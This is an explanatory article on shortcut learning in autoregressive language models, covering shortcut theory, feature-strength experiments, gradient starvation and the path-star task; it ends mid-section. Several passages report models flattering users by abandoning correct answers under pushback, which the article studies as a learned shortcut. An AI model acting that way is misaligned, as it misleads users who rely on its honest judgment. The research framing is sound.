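# Shortcut learning in autoregressive language models and whether it can be unlearned

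## What is a shortcut, and what would count as unlearning it?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data for the wrong reason, so it fails where that reason no longer applies. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that drop a correct answer when the user pushes back, change their answers when multiple-choice options are reordered, and rely on demographic stereotypes in decisions about people. Habits like "agree with the user" reduced error during training but cause errors afterwards. Unlearning such a habit can be defined in several ways, and a model can meet one definition while failing another.

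### How a language model learns

An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Developers train it on existing text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next at each position. They do this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all positions.

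During this training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the trained model generates text, each new token depends instead on the model's own earlier output.

A language model processes its input through many layers to make a prediction. At each token position, every layer computes a vector called a hidden state, typically a few thousand numbers long. These vectors carry information the model has extracted from the earlier text to the prediction, so researchers search them for traces of a text's language, subject or tone.

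Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller or narrower dataset. A simple way to turn a language model into a classifier is to fine-tune it on prompts that contain a passage and end with "Answer:", with the label as the next token. The loss can cover every token of the example or only the label, and Matton and colleagues tried both.

### Spanish code and English prose

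Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell computer code from ordinary prose, but all the code in the training set happens to be in Spanish and all the prose in English. Two rules fit the data perfectly. One sorts passages by whether they are code, and the other by whether they are Spanish. Showing the classifier a passage of Spanish prose would test which rule it learned.

*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post from a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The fine-tuned classifier sorted by language, putting Spanish prose with the code. The author is about 80% confident that the overall story is right, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the post's many conclusions is wrong.

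In this example, being code is the intended feature, the property that determines the right answer, and language is the shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer on Spanish code and English prose, which are consistent examples, and the wrong answer on Spanish prose and English code, which are conflicting examples. The training set would be balanced if it held all four kinds in equal numbers, because language would then carry no information about the label.

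The skewed training set contains no conflicting examples, so "Spanish" is the worse rule only relative to what the person who collected the data intended.

### Where the term comes from

That point is central to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that established the term. It classifies decision rules by how well they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new samples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on new samples and fail only when the test data differ systematically from the training data, while the intended solution works on those data too.

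Their toy case is a network that learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures laid out the same way but did no better than chance once the positions no longer followed the pattern, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. A conventional test set is drawn at random from the same pool as the training set, so it contains the same coincidence and can't be used to distinguish these rules. Less artificial cases have the same structure. Networks recognise cows on grass and miss them on a beach. One pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and poorly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part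 from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

Shortcut learning was studied under other names before it got this one. Geirhos and colleagues list "dataset bias", "anti-causal learning", "learning under covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect" among its earlier labels, and psychologists who work with animals call it unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

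*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) attributed shortcut learning to skewed datasets, model architecture and the dynamics of learning. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues built a test suite around six types of shortcut in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* and found that large models rely on them to varying degrees. Some cues are much harder to notice than a change of language. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* documents models that associate a subject area with a sentence pattern (a frequent sequence of parts of speech) so strongly that the pattern sometimes overrides the prompt's meaning.

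*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates shortcuts that a model already has from those it picks up from examples in the prompt. Picking up a shortcut from the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the shortcut goes away with the prompt, so unlearning is a problem for the shortcuts the model already has.

### How far a shortcut moves the answer

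Under some idealising assumptions, Matton and colleagues derive an exact formula for how strongly a shortcut influences a model. In one of their experiments, a model sees a mathematics problem and a proposed solution and must judge whether the solution is correct. A sentence at the end gives the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the training data, that sentence follows 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The user's opinion is the shortcut, and the mathematics is the intended feature.

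Call the label "positive" if the solution is correct, and call the shortcut's value s. Suppose that, once the label is fixed, the content of the solution and the value of the shortcut are independent of each other. Bayes' rule then says that the odds of "positive" given both are the odds given the content alone, multiplied by the ratio of how often s occurs with each label. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

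log-odds(positive | content, s) = log-odds(positive | content) + λ(s)

λ(s) = ln [ P(s | positive) / P(s | negative) ]

For "I think this solution is incorrect", λ is ln(0.05 / 0.95), or about −2.94. If a solution's content alone makes it 70% likely to be correct, its log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Adding λ gives −2.10, or a probability of about 11%. If the user had written "I think this solution is correct" instead, λ would have been +2.94 and the probability about 98%. With the sceptical sentence, the probability would reach 50% only if the content alone made the solution 95% likely to be correct.

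A model that returns 11% here is giving the correct answer for its training data. The problem arises when the relation between opinion and correctness changes, and fitting the same data more closely cannot solve it.

The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that the shortcut and the content are independent given the label. This holds in the experiment because the researchers assigned opinions at random within each class, but real users presumably object more often to glaring errors than to subtle ones. The second is that the model's output matches the true probabilities in the training data, which no real model does exactly. The third is that every value of the shortcut occurs with both labels. The Spanish example violates the third assumption because no prose in the training set is Spanish, which makes λ(Spanish) infinite. If the content identifies prose with certainty, its log-odds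 are infinite in the other direction, so the sum is undefined. When the confounding is perfect, the training distribution does not determine how the model will treat Spanish prose, and the outcome depends on which feature training leads the model to use.

How well do real models match the picture? Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on the mathematics task and on a second one, telling attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Each model then faced test data in which the shortcut matched the training pattern, carried no information, or ran the opposite way. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. These are the averages for training on all tokens:

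| Task and training data | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, skewed data | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
| Mathematics, balanced data | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, skewed data | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| Occupation, balanced data | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

On the reversed mathematics test, the skewed models were right 5.9% of the time. A rule that used only the user's opinion would have scored 5%. On occupation, the models were right 29% of the time, so the biographies still had some influence. An additive term roughly predicts this difference. The shortcut adds the same amount in both tasks, but a biography gives much stronger evidence of a person's job than these models can extract from a worked solution (compare the rows for balanced data), and stronger evidence outweighs the shortcut more often.

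The same six models used the mathematics shortcut even without the skewed fine-tuning. As released, they scored 0.948 when the user's opinion matched the truth in the usual way and 0.113 when that was reversed. They had already learned to agree with the user during their developers' training.

### Four tests

An attempt to unlearn a shortcut can have three outcomes. In suppression, the behaviour stops but the mechanism that produces it remains. In removal, the model stops using the shortcut internally, and the shortcut doesn't return after brief further training. In the third outcome, the information itself is gone, so nothing in the hidden states distinguishes Spanish from English any more. Four tests can show which outcome has occurred.

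**Accuracy on conflicting examples.** This test measures how often the classifier is right on Spanish prose and English code. It is the easiest test to run and the one most papers report, but a good score on conflicting examples alone proves little, because a model that had learned the opposite shortcut, "Spanish means prose", would get every one of them right. The classifier also has to be accurate on consistent examples. Matton and colleagues formalize this requirement by calling a predictor shortcut-invariant if its expected loss stays the same however the shortcut and the label are related in the test data. In the table above, training on balanced data comes close to meeting this requirement, but training on skewed data does not.

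**Causal use.** Change the shortcut, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the answer moves. The change can be made in the text. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers: one language model proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts, each with a small program that detects the pattern, and another writes edited versions of the texts to check whether the pattern really drives the prediction. When the formula above holds, the difference in log-odds between two such edits is exactly λ(s) − λ(s′), a direct reading of the shortcut's strength. (Averaging a model's answers over edits of this kind can also correct it at the moment of use, without any retraining.)

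However, edits to the text test only how the model's output depends on its input. Suppose one layer still pushes Spanish passages towards "code" and a later layer, added by fine-tuning, pushes them back by the same amount. Editing the text would show no effect. To detect this, a researcher has to intervene on the hidden states, for instance by replacing the part that encodes Spanish with its English counterpart between the two layers. The shortcut counts as removed only if such interventions also leave the answer unchanged.

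To test whether the language of the passage can still be read from the hidden states, researchers can train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that takes those states as input. If no probe does better than chance, the information is probably gone.

**Return after brief retraining.** Researchers can fine-tune the repaired model for a few more steps and repeat the first test. If the old errors come back almost at once, the model still had the mechanism that produced them. But a handful of Spanish code samples might teach the shortcut to any model, so researchers should check whether the repaired model picks it up faster than one that never had it. A shortcut that returns after training on unrelated text is stronger evidence that the mechanism survived, since nothing in that text could have taught it.

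### Why readable information can be harmless

A repaired model can fail the readability test and still be free of the shortcut. A classifier of code and prose does not need to lose the ability to distinguish Spanish from English, and a model that also translates or answers questions needs that ability. Unlearning the shortcut requires removing the link from language to label. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to remove the correlations that fine-tuning introduced without removing the underlying factors.

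Language is among the hardest properties to hide in a model's representations. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that a classifier can tell languages apart from sentence vectors alone across the model's layers, and that Spanish and Portuguese are the most distinctive in the middle and final layers. If unlearning a shortcut required that a classifier be unable to identify the language, hardly any multilingual model could meet that standard.

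There is direct evidence that how well a probe can read a feature from a model doesn't show how much the model uses it. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares models that judge whether two texts share an author. Their performance differed four-fold depending on how the training scored a pair of texts, yet probes recovered the same stylistic features, such as word length and punctuation, equally well and at the same layers in all of them. The performance gap more plausibly came from how the models used those features. These models were encoders, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting it token by token, so the result applies to autoregressive models only by analogy. The Redwood post reports a similar finding for an autoregressive model. When the instruction named the intended feature, the fine-tuned classifier's answers shifted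 towards that feature, but its representation of the passage barely changed.

Probes can also mislead, because they can reach high accuracy even on random control tasks. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites this result, from Hewitt and Liang, as a reason not to draw conclusions from probe accuracy alone. A probe is also a trained classifier, so it may have learned a shortcut even when it seems to have found the intended feature. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to predict language learners' proficiency from hidden states. Performance dropped by 37.9% on data from outside the training distribution, apparently because the probes relied on the language and topic of the texts.

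### Unlearning a shortcut and deleting data

"Unlearning" also has a perhaps more familiar meaning, which is making a model forget particular training data or facts, such as one person's records or the text of a copyrighted book. He, Zha and Wang used the verb in the shortcut sense when they titled their paper *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, which *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* cites.

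Unlearning a shortcut differs from deleting a record because no single document is at fault. Every passage of Spanish code in the training set is a good example with a correct label, and the problem is the pattern across the whole set. Deleting half the passages at random would leave that pattern just as strong. The standard of success also differs. Deletion has failed if a probe can still recover a deleted address from the model's hidden states, but a model can unlearn the shortcut and still be able to tell Spanish from English.

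## Why does a model learn the shortcut first, and does training lock it in?

The labels in the Spanish-code example did not favour sorting by language, so the explanation must lie in the model and the training procedure. Roughly, training favours the feature that a model can extract and use most easily, and once that feature fits the examples, there is little pressure to learn another. In the simplest models, better data can later undo the shortcut, but traces of it fade slowly.

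### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input and use it). Availability makes no difference to a statistically optimal classifier.

To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, one serving as the shortcut and the other as the intended feature. The sign of each number matched the label with a fixed probability, called its predictivity. They multiplied each number by its own amplitude and wrote it into a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. A larger amplitude makes a number more prominent in the input but no more informative. They measured bias as how much more a trained network relied on the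 shortcut than the optimal classifier did.

When both features were 90% accurate, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. If the gap in amplitude was wide enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less accurate. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units.

Their theory of very wide two-layer networks gives a rule for when this happens. In a linear network, amplitude has no effect on which feature dominates. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the feature with the larger a × μ dominates, where a is the feature's amplitude and μ is how far its average in each class lies from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04, so the less accurate feature dominates once its amplitude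 is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and approximates the ReLU network, and the theory predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

A similar effect occurs in text. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, fine-tuned BERT, an older encoder model, to sort short texts into four emotions. In one version of the data, they inserted the word "honestly" more often the more intense the emotion was, from never in neutral texts to always in excited ones. In another, they inserted one of 15 similar phrases, such as "frankly speaking", with the same probabilities. The correlation was equally strong in both versions, but a single recurring word is presumably easier to learn. When the test data reversed the correlation, accuracy fell from 91% to 20% for the single word and from 91% to 50% for the phrases. They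 also tested Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not always more robust.

### One strength per feature

The Spanish-code experiment was one of 1,326 contests between features in a 2026 study of Qwen3-1.7B. The study covers 37 features of a text, including its language, its formality, whether it contains a planted nonsense string and whether it contains a lie. These features form 663 usable pairs, and the study tested each pair twice, for example once with Spanish code against English prose and once with English code against Spanish prose. Every training set confounded its two features perfectly, and both were 100% predictive, so differences in predictivity cannot explain which one the model learned.

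The author scored each contest by the average log-odds with which the classifier followed feature A rather than feature B on conflicting examples. These margins were close to differences between single numbers, one per feature:

margin(A over B) ≈ S(A) − S(B)

Chess ratings work the same way. Each player has one number, and the expected result depends on the difference between the two players' numbers. To test the idea, each pair was left out in turn and its result was predicted from strengths estimated on all the other pairs. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of held-out pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. So the outcome depends mostly on how strong each feature is for that model and training method, and much less on the particular pairing.

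There were exceptions. A classifier fine-tuned to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned.

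Among the strongest features were language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters), which show throughout a passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, one text explained in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. Every sentence in it was false, and the classifier still put it in the unemotional class, at odds of about 270 to 1. This is bad news for anyone who wants to train a detector of lies, because almost any other regularity in the examples could win. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the safety-relevant features were stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness especially, though most still ranked low. (The section on working without balanced data returns to the effect of naming the intended feature in the prompt.)

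It is only partly clear what makes a feature strong. For probes, strength closely follows how far the feature moves the model's average hidden state. For fine-tuning, the rank correlation with that distance is only 0.63, but it rises to 0.85 when the hidden state is measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The author could not explain the difference.

The author expects at least one of the study's conclusions to be wrong and also doubts its rigour. AI agents did most of the work of running the experiments, and the author checked samples of the results without reviewing the code in detail. The author worries most about the pipeline in which one language model wrote the passages and another checked them. The ranking recurred in four other models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 under fine-tuning, but if those tests reused the generated passages, any flaw in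 the passages would affect these results too.

### Gradient starvation

Availability helps explain which feature a model learns first, but not why the other remains less well learned, since the model could go on to learn both.

Training can lock in a shortcut partly because the loss gives little signal on examples the model already gets right with confidence. If a classifier gives the right answer probability p, its loss on that example is −ln p, and the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the right answer is −(1 − p). The size of the slope falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, which is fifty times smaller. The slope depends only on p, so if "Spanish" alone gets the model to 99%, the weights that could have learned to recognise code receive almost no signal from that example.

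*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a definition. They assign each feature a strength s, computed from the network's gradients on the training data at the start of training, and measure the network's response z* to the feature once training has reached its optimum. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

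dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this happens whenever feature 1 is the stronger of two features that overlap slightly across the training examples. The proof covers a two-class task and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights, trained with the usual classification loss and a little weight decay. Under these conditions, training longer doesn't help, because the inequality describes the end point of training. Hermann and colleagues object that the strength s mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two causes the starvation.

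Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect with two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

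In a second experiment, a network had to sort images of handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Pezeshki and colleagues had flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident, raised this to 68.4%, although the researchers chose the penalty's settings with access to the test data. Both networks were right 9.4% of the time when shown colours without digits, so both had learned the colour rule, but the penalised network had also learned shape.

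They compare this to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every move in the book right, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They think the harm comes from not learning chess, and that learning to follow the arrows does little damage by itself.

Starvation can't be the whole explanation, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that a network can still favour the shortcut when a penalty limits its confidence. They analyse a linear network trained with squared loss on data that fall into clusters, where the examples that share the shortcut form the largest clusters. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the trained network's weight on the direction of cluster k is

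w_k = π_k m / (v + π_k m²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one holding 5% gets 0.09. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. In noisy data, then, the network leans on the big clusters, and since this is the optimum for the training data, more training on the same data won't change it.

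Saturation, in which a model fits examples so well that they yield almost no gradient, can also work against the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports this effect in small transformers, which are discussed in the section on fine-tuning.

### A toy model of growth and decay

A model with two weights shows how a feature can reinforce itself during training and what happens when the data change. It is an illustration and proves nothing about language models. Let each feature's overall weight w be the product of two equal weights, one that reads the feature and one that passes it on to the output. Each of them changes in proportion to the other, so gradient descent on both gives

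dw/dt = −2w · dL/dw

where L is the loss and t is training time. Because of the factor w, a feature with a larger weight grows faster under the same gradient. This is the sense in which the feature is self-reinforcing.

Early in training, the weights are too small to reduce the error much, so −dL/dw is nearly constant for each feature. Call it the feature's signal strength. With squared loss (half the mean squared error) it equals the feature's covariance with the label, so it rises with predictivity and with amplitude. If the strengths are 1 and 0.5 and both weights start at the same small value w₀, then

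w₁ = w₀e^(2t) and w₂ = w₀e^t

By the time the first weight has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown tenfold. Without the factor w, the first would have gained only twice as much as the second. This pattern holds only early in training, because the error shrinks and growth slows as the model begins to fit the data.

Now suppose that the shortcut's weight has reached 1 and the intended feature's weight 0.1, and that someone switches to balanced data. Let the two features be independent, each with variance 1, and let the label equal the intended feature. The loss is then ½[(1 − w_int)² + w_short²], and the weights obey

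dw_int/dt = 2w_int(1 − w_int)

dw_short/dt = −2w_short²

The second equation has the solution w_short = 1/(1 + 2t).

| Time since the switch | Intended weight | Shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 49.5 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The intended feature recovers quickly, but the shortcut fades slowly because the factor that sped up its growth now slows its decline. The shortcut's weight takes 49.5 time units to fall to 0.01, compared with about 4.6 in a plain linear model without that factor. The intended weight takes 2.2 units to go from 0.1 to 0.9 in both models.

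If both features take the values +1 and −1, the model classifies every conflicting example correctly from about t = 0.84. But accuracy alone doesn't show that the shortcut has been unlearned, because flipping it still changes the output by 0.37 at t = 2.2. If the skewed data returned at that point, the shortcut would start to regrow from 0.19 instead of from almost nothing.

In the toy model, the shortcut's weight shrinks slowly, but nothing makes it permanent. The model leaves out much of real training, however. Real classifiers usually train with a loss whose gradient fades on confident examples, and their features may overlap inside the model instead of having separate weights. Weight decay would make the slow late decline faster and exponential, and the gradient rescaling in many optimisers would also change the timing. Recovery also depends on the intended feature having kept some weight.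 Each tenfold cut in that weight's starting value adds about 1.15 time units, and a weight of exactly zero would never grow.

### Do less simplified networks forget?

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a similar result about growth for a two-layer ReLU network. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, are equal. Neither input predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples.

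The network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. The weights in its two layers develop matching signs, and each layer then speeds up the other's growth, much as in the toy model. Once the network fits the consistent examples well, learning slows while the intended feature is still small. As the number of inputs grows, if the share of conflicting examples shrinks faster than one over the logarithm of that number, accuracy tends to 100% on consistent examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut.

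The outlook is better when the share of conflicting examples stays fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network then eventually learns the intended rule. It also keeps the shortcut, and the two end up in separate groups of neurons. Because the training data stay skewed, the shortcut still works on most examples, and there is little reason to expect its weight to fall. In the toy model, by contrast, the switch to balanced data made the shortcut useless.

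Networks can lose features they have learned. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) analyses very wide two-layer networks in which the first layer quickly aligns with a feature and the second layer then drifts slowly. The direction of that drift determines whether the network gradually loses the feature, and larger initial weights in the second layer make this less likely. The analysis covers learned features in general, so it gives no reason to expect a network to lose a shortcut before other features.

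### How varied data can prevent a shortcut

Training data can sometimes steer a model away from a shortcut without containing any examples that conflict with it. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) show this in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, using a copying task in small transformers. Each sequence contains the same trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the model must produce the token that followed the first. The general solution is an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it.

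But in every training sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, equals the number between its answer token and the second trigger. The answer is therefore at position (T + 1)/2, where T is the position of the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each gap, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5, so a model can answer correctly by learning to copy from position 5 whenever it is at position 9. This positional shortcut fails only when the two gaps differ.

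Which solution the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, Kawata and colleagues measure variety by the "max-sum ratio"

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

A low ratio R means the gap length varies a lot. If the gap is always 3, R is 1. If it is equally likely to be any length from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained model copies correctly for every combination of gaps that fits in its context. If R is above the upper threshold, the model fails on some sequences.

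Training on a gap of 3 strengthens a link from position 9 to position 5, while training on a gap of 4 strengthens a different link, from position 11 to position 6. Varying the gap therefore spreads the positional signal over many links. The link from a trigger to the token that followed its earlier occurrence is the same for every gap, so all the sequences strengthen it. R compares the strongest positional link with this accumulated one. Having N triggers divides the accumulated signal among N tokens, so the threshold falls as 1/N.

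Longer gaps also lower R. If the gaps start at length 1 and are equally likely, the range must grow exponentially with N to reach the threshold, but if they start at around N, a range proportional to N is enough. Since long sequences take more compute to process, Kawata and colleagues work out which distribution needs the least compute while meeting a limit of R = 1/N. That distribution uses gaps of 1 to N with probabilities proportional to their length, so for four triggers the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

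The theorem holds under restrictive conditions. The transformer has a single layer, and training takes one large gradient step on each of two weight matrices that start at zero. Each input vector already includes the identity of the previous token, which a transformer would normally need another layer to work out. The number of triggers must also be small compared with the cube root of the vocabulary size, and the version for finite data needs large samples. A more ordinary experiment trained all the weights of a three-layer transformer together with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Greater variety again improved copying on unequal gaps and reduced positional errors, though the change was less sharp.

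In Hermann and colleagues' terms, varying the gaps made the shortcut less available but left its predictivity at 100%. Similarly, one could write the code in a dozen languages and the prose in a dozen others. Language would still predict the label perfectly, but only through many separate associations. It's unclear whether that would be enough for a pretrained model, which may already represent related languages in similar ways. The copying result also depends on the model representing each position separately, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts arise when a model encodes relative distances instead. They studied models trained from scratch, so their theorem doesn't show that varied data would dislodge a positional shortcut a model has already learned. It also doesn't cover the shortcuts that teacher forcing creates, which the next section discusses.

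## How does next-token training create shortcuts of its own?

The shortcuts described so far came from the data, where some feature of the input happened to correlate with the right answer. Teacher forcing can produce another kind. While a model learns to predict the fifth token of an answer, it sees the correct first four, and those may reveal the fifth. The model can then fit most of the answer without learning how to work it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a small puzzle to demonstrate this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, and researchers debate the same puzzle in much of the later work.

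### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one start node, from which several separate arms run outwards. The model receives the graph as a list of edges in random order, followed by the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal. Here is an example with two arms and five nodes to a path:

```
      12 → 3 → 40 → 21
    ↗
  5
    ↘
      8 → 33 → 17 → 9
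```

The prompt might list the edges as 33→17, 5→12, 40→21, 8→33, 3→40, 17→9, 5→8, 12→3, and give 5 as the start and 9 as the goal. The correct answer is the path 5, 8, 33, 17, 9. Every graph has different node numbers, so a model can't solve a new graph from memory.

The only real decision comes right after the start node, where the path could go to 8 or to 12. Working backwards makes it easy. Only one edge leads into 9, and it comes from 17. Only one leads into 17, from 33, and only one into 33, from 8. Under teacher forcing, though, most of the answer doesn't require this:

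| Correct answer so far | Next node | A rule that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Trace the path back from 9 |
| 5, 8 | 33 | Find the edge that starts at 8 |
| 5, 8, 33 | 17 | Find the edge that starts at 33 |
| 5, 8, 33, 17 | 9 | Find the edge that starts at 17 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule in the last three rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. More data can't reveal the cheat, because the correct prefix shows the next node in every training example. The cheat fails only when the model generates its own prefix. For example, a model that wrongly starts with 12 will then follow the edges to 21.

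### Why the first node goes unlearned

The cheat requires one simple lookup, which an induction head can perform, so the model quickly learns to predict the later nodes. Those nodes then contribute almost no gradient, as in gradient starvation, and the model is left with only the first node of the answer to learn from.

That node is hard to learn on its own. Getting from 9 back to 8 takes three successive lookups, and one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a hopeless one. If a learner had ten candidate operations for each lookup, it would face 1,000 combinations with no signal that it was getting closer. The later nodes could have served as intermediate steps, since 17 is one lookup from the goal and 33 is two, but the model has already fitted them using the cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan state a version of this as a proposition, in which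 the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but they argue for it informally rather than prove it. The proposition also depends on assumptions that the path-star task may not meet, because every step in that task is the same operation, and they concede that a model inclined to repeat one operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

The experimental case is stronger. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each shape: GPT-2 large, which had already been through ordinary pretraining, and two models that started from scratch, a small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. These are GPT-2 large's results on new graphs of the same shape, in percent:

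| Training or test | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an arm at random | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary training | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Same model, placed on a random arm: follows it to the end | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Training on the first node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
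| Training with the correct prefix withheld | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Training on the path in reverse | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the model picks an arm at random and then follows it almost perfectly. The other two architectures behaved similarly, except on the graphs with 20 arms, where all three had difficulty fitting the training data.

Training on the first node alone also fails. If the cheat had actively interfered with learning the first node, removing the rest of the path should have helped. Following edges is harmless in itself, and is the right way to finish a path once the first node is correct. The cheat does damage because it lets the model predict the later nodes without learning how to find the first, so those nodes no longer provide the supervision it needs to learn that.

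Teacherless training withholds the prefix by replacing each answer token in the input with a meaningless dummy token while keeping the targets the same, so the model has to predict 33 without having seen 8. Trained this way, GPT-2 large learned the first node on three of the five shapes in the table. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards. But teacherless training is hard. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graphs and Mamba on none, and in most failures the models could not even fit the training data.

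Reversing the path removes the difficulty, because each node can then be found from the previous one with a single lookup. Reversal helps diagnose the failure, but it is a poor general fix because someone has to know in advance which order makes the task easy.

Three-digit addition provides some evidence beyond graphs, since teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training, though slightly more than training with the digits written in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models trained on novels fit a plot's resolution from the events before it and so never learn to plan the twist. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

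### Is teacher forcing to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) traces part of the failure to the way the task presents the graph. Frydenlund trained small transformers from scratch on 2 million graphs with two to five arms and ran each setting 11 times. He counted a run as successful if the model got at least 95% of paths right. He reproduced the failure on the original task, including the failure on the first node alone. He then changed the task step by step while keeping ordinary next-token training.

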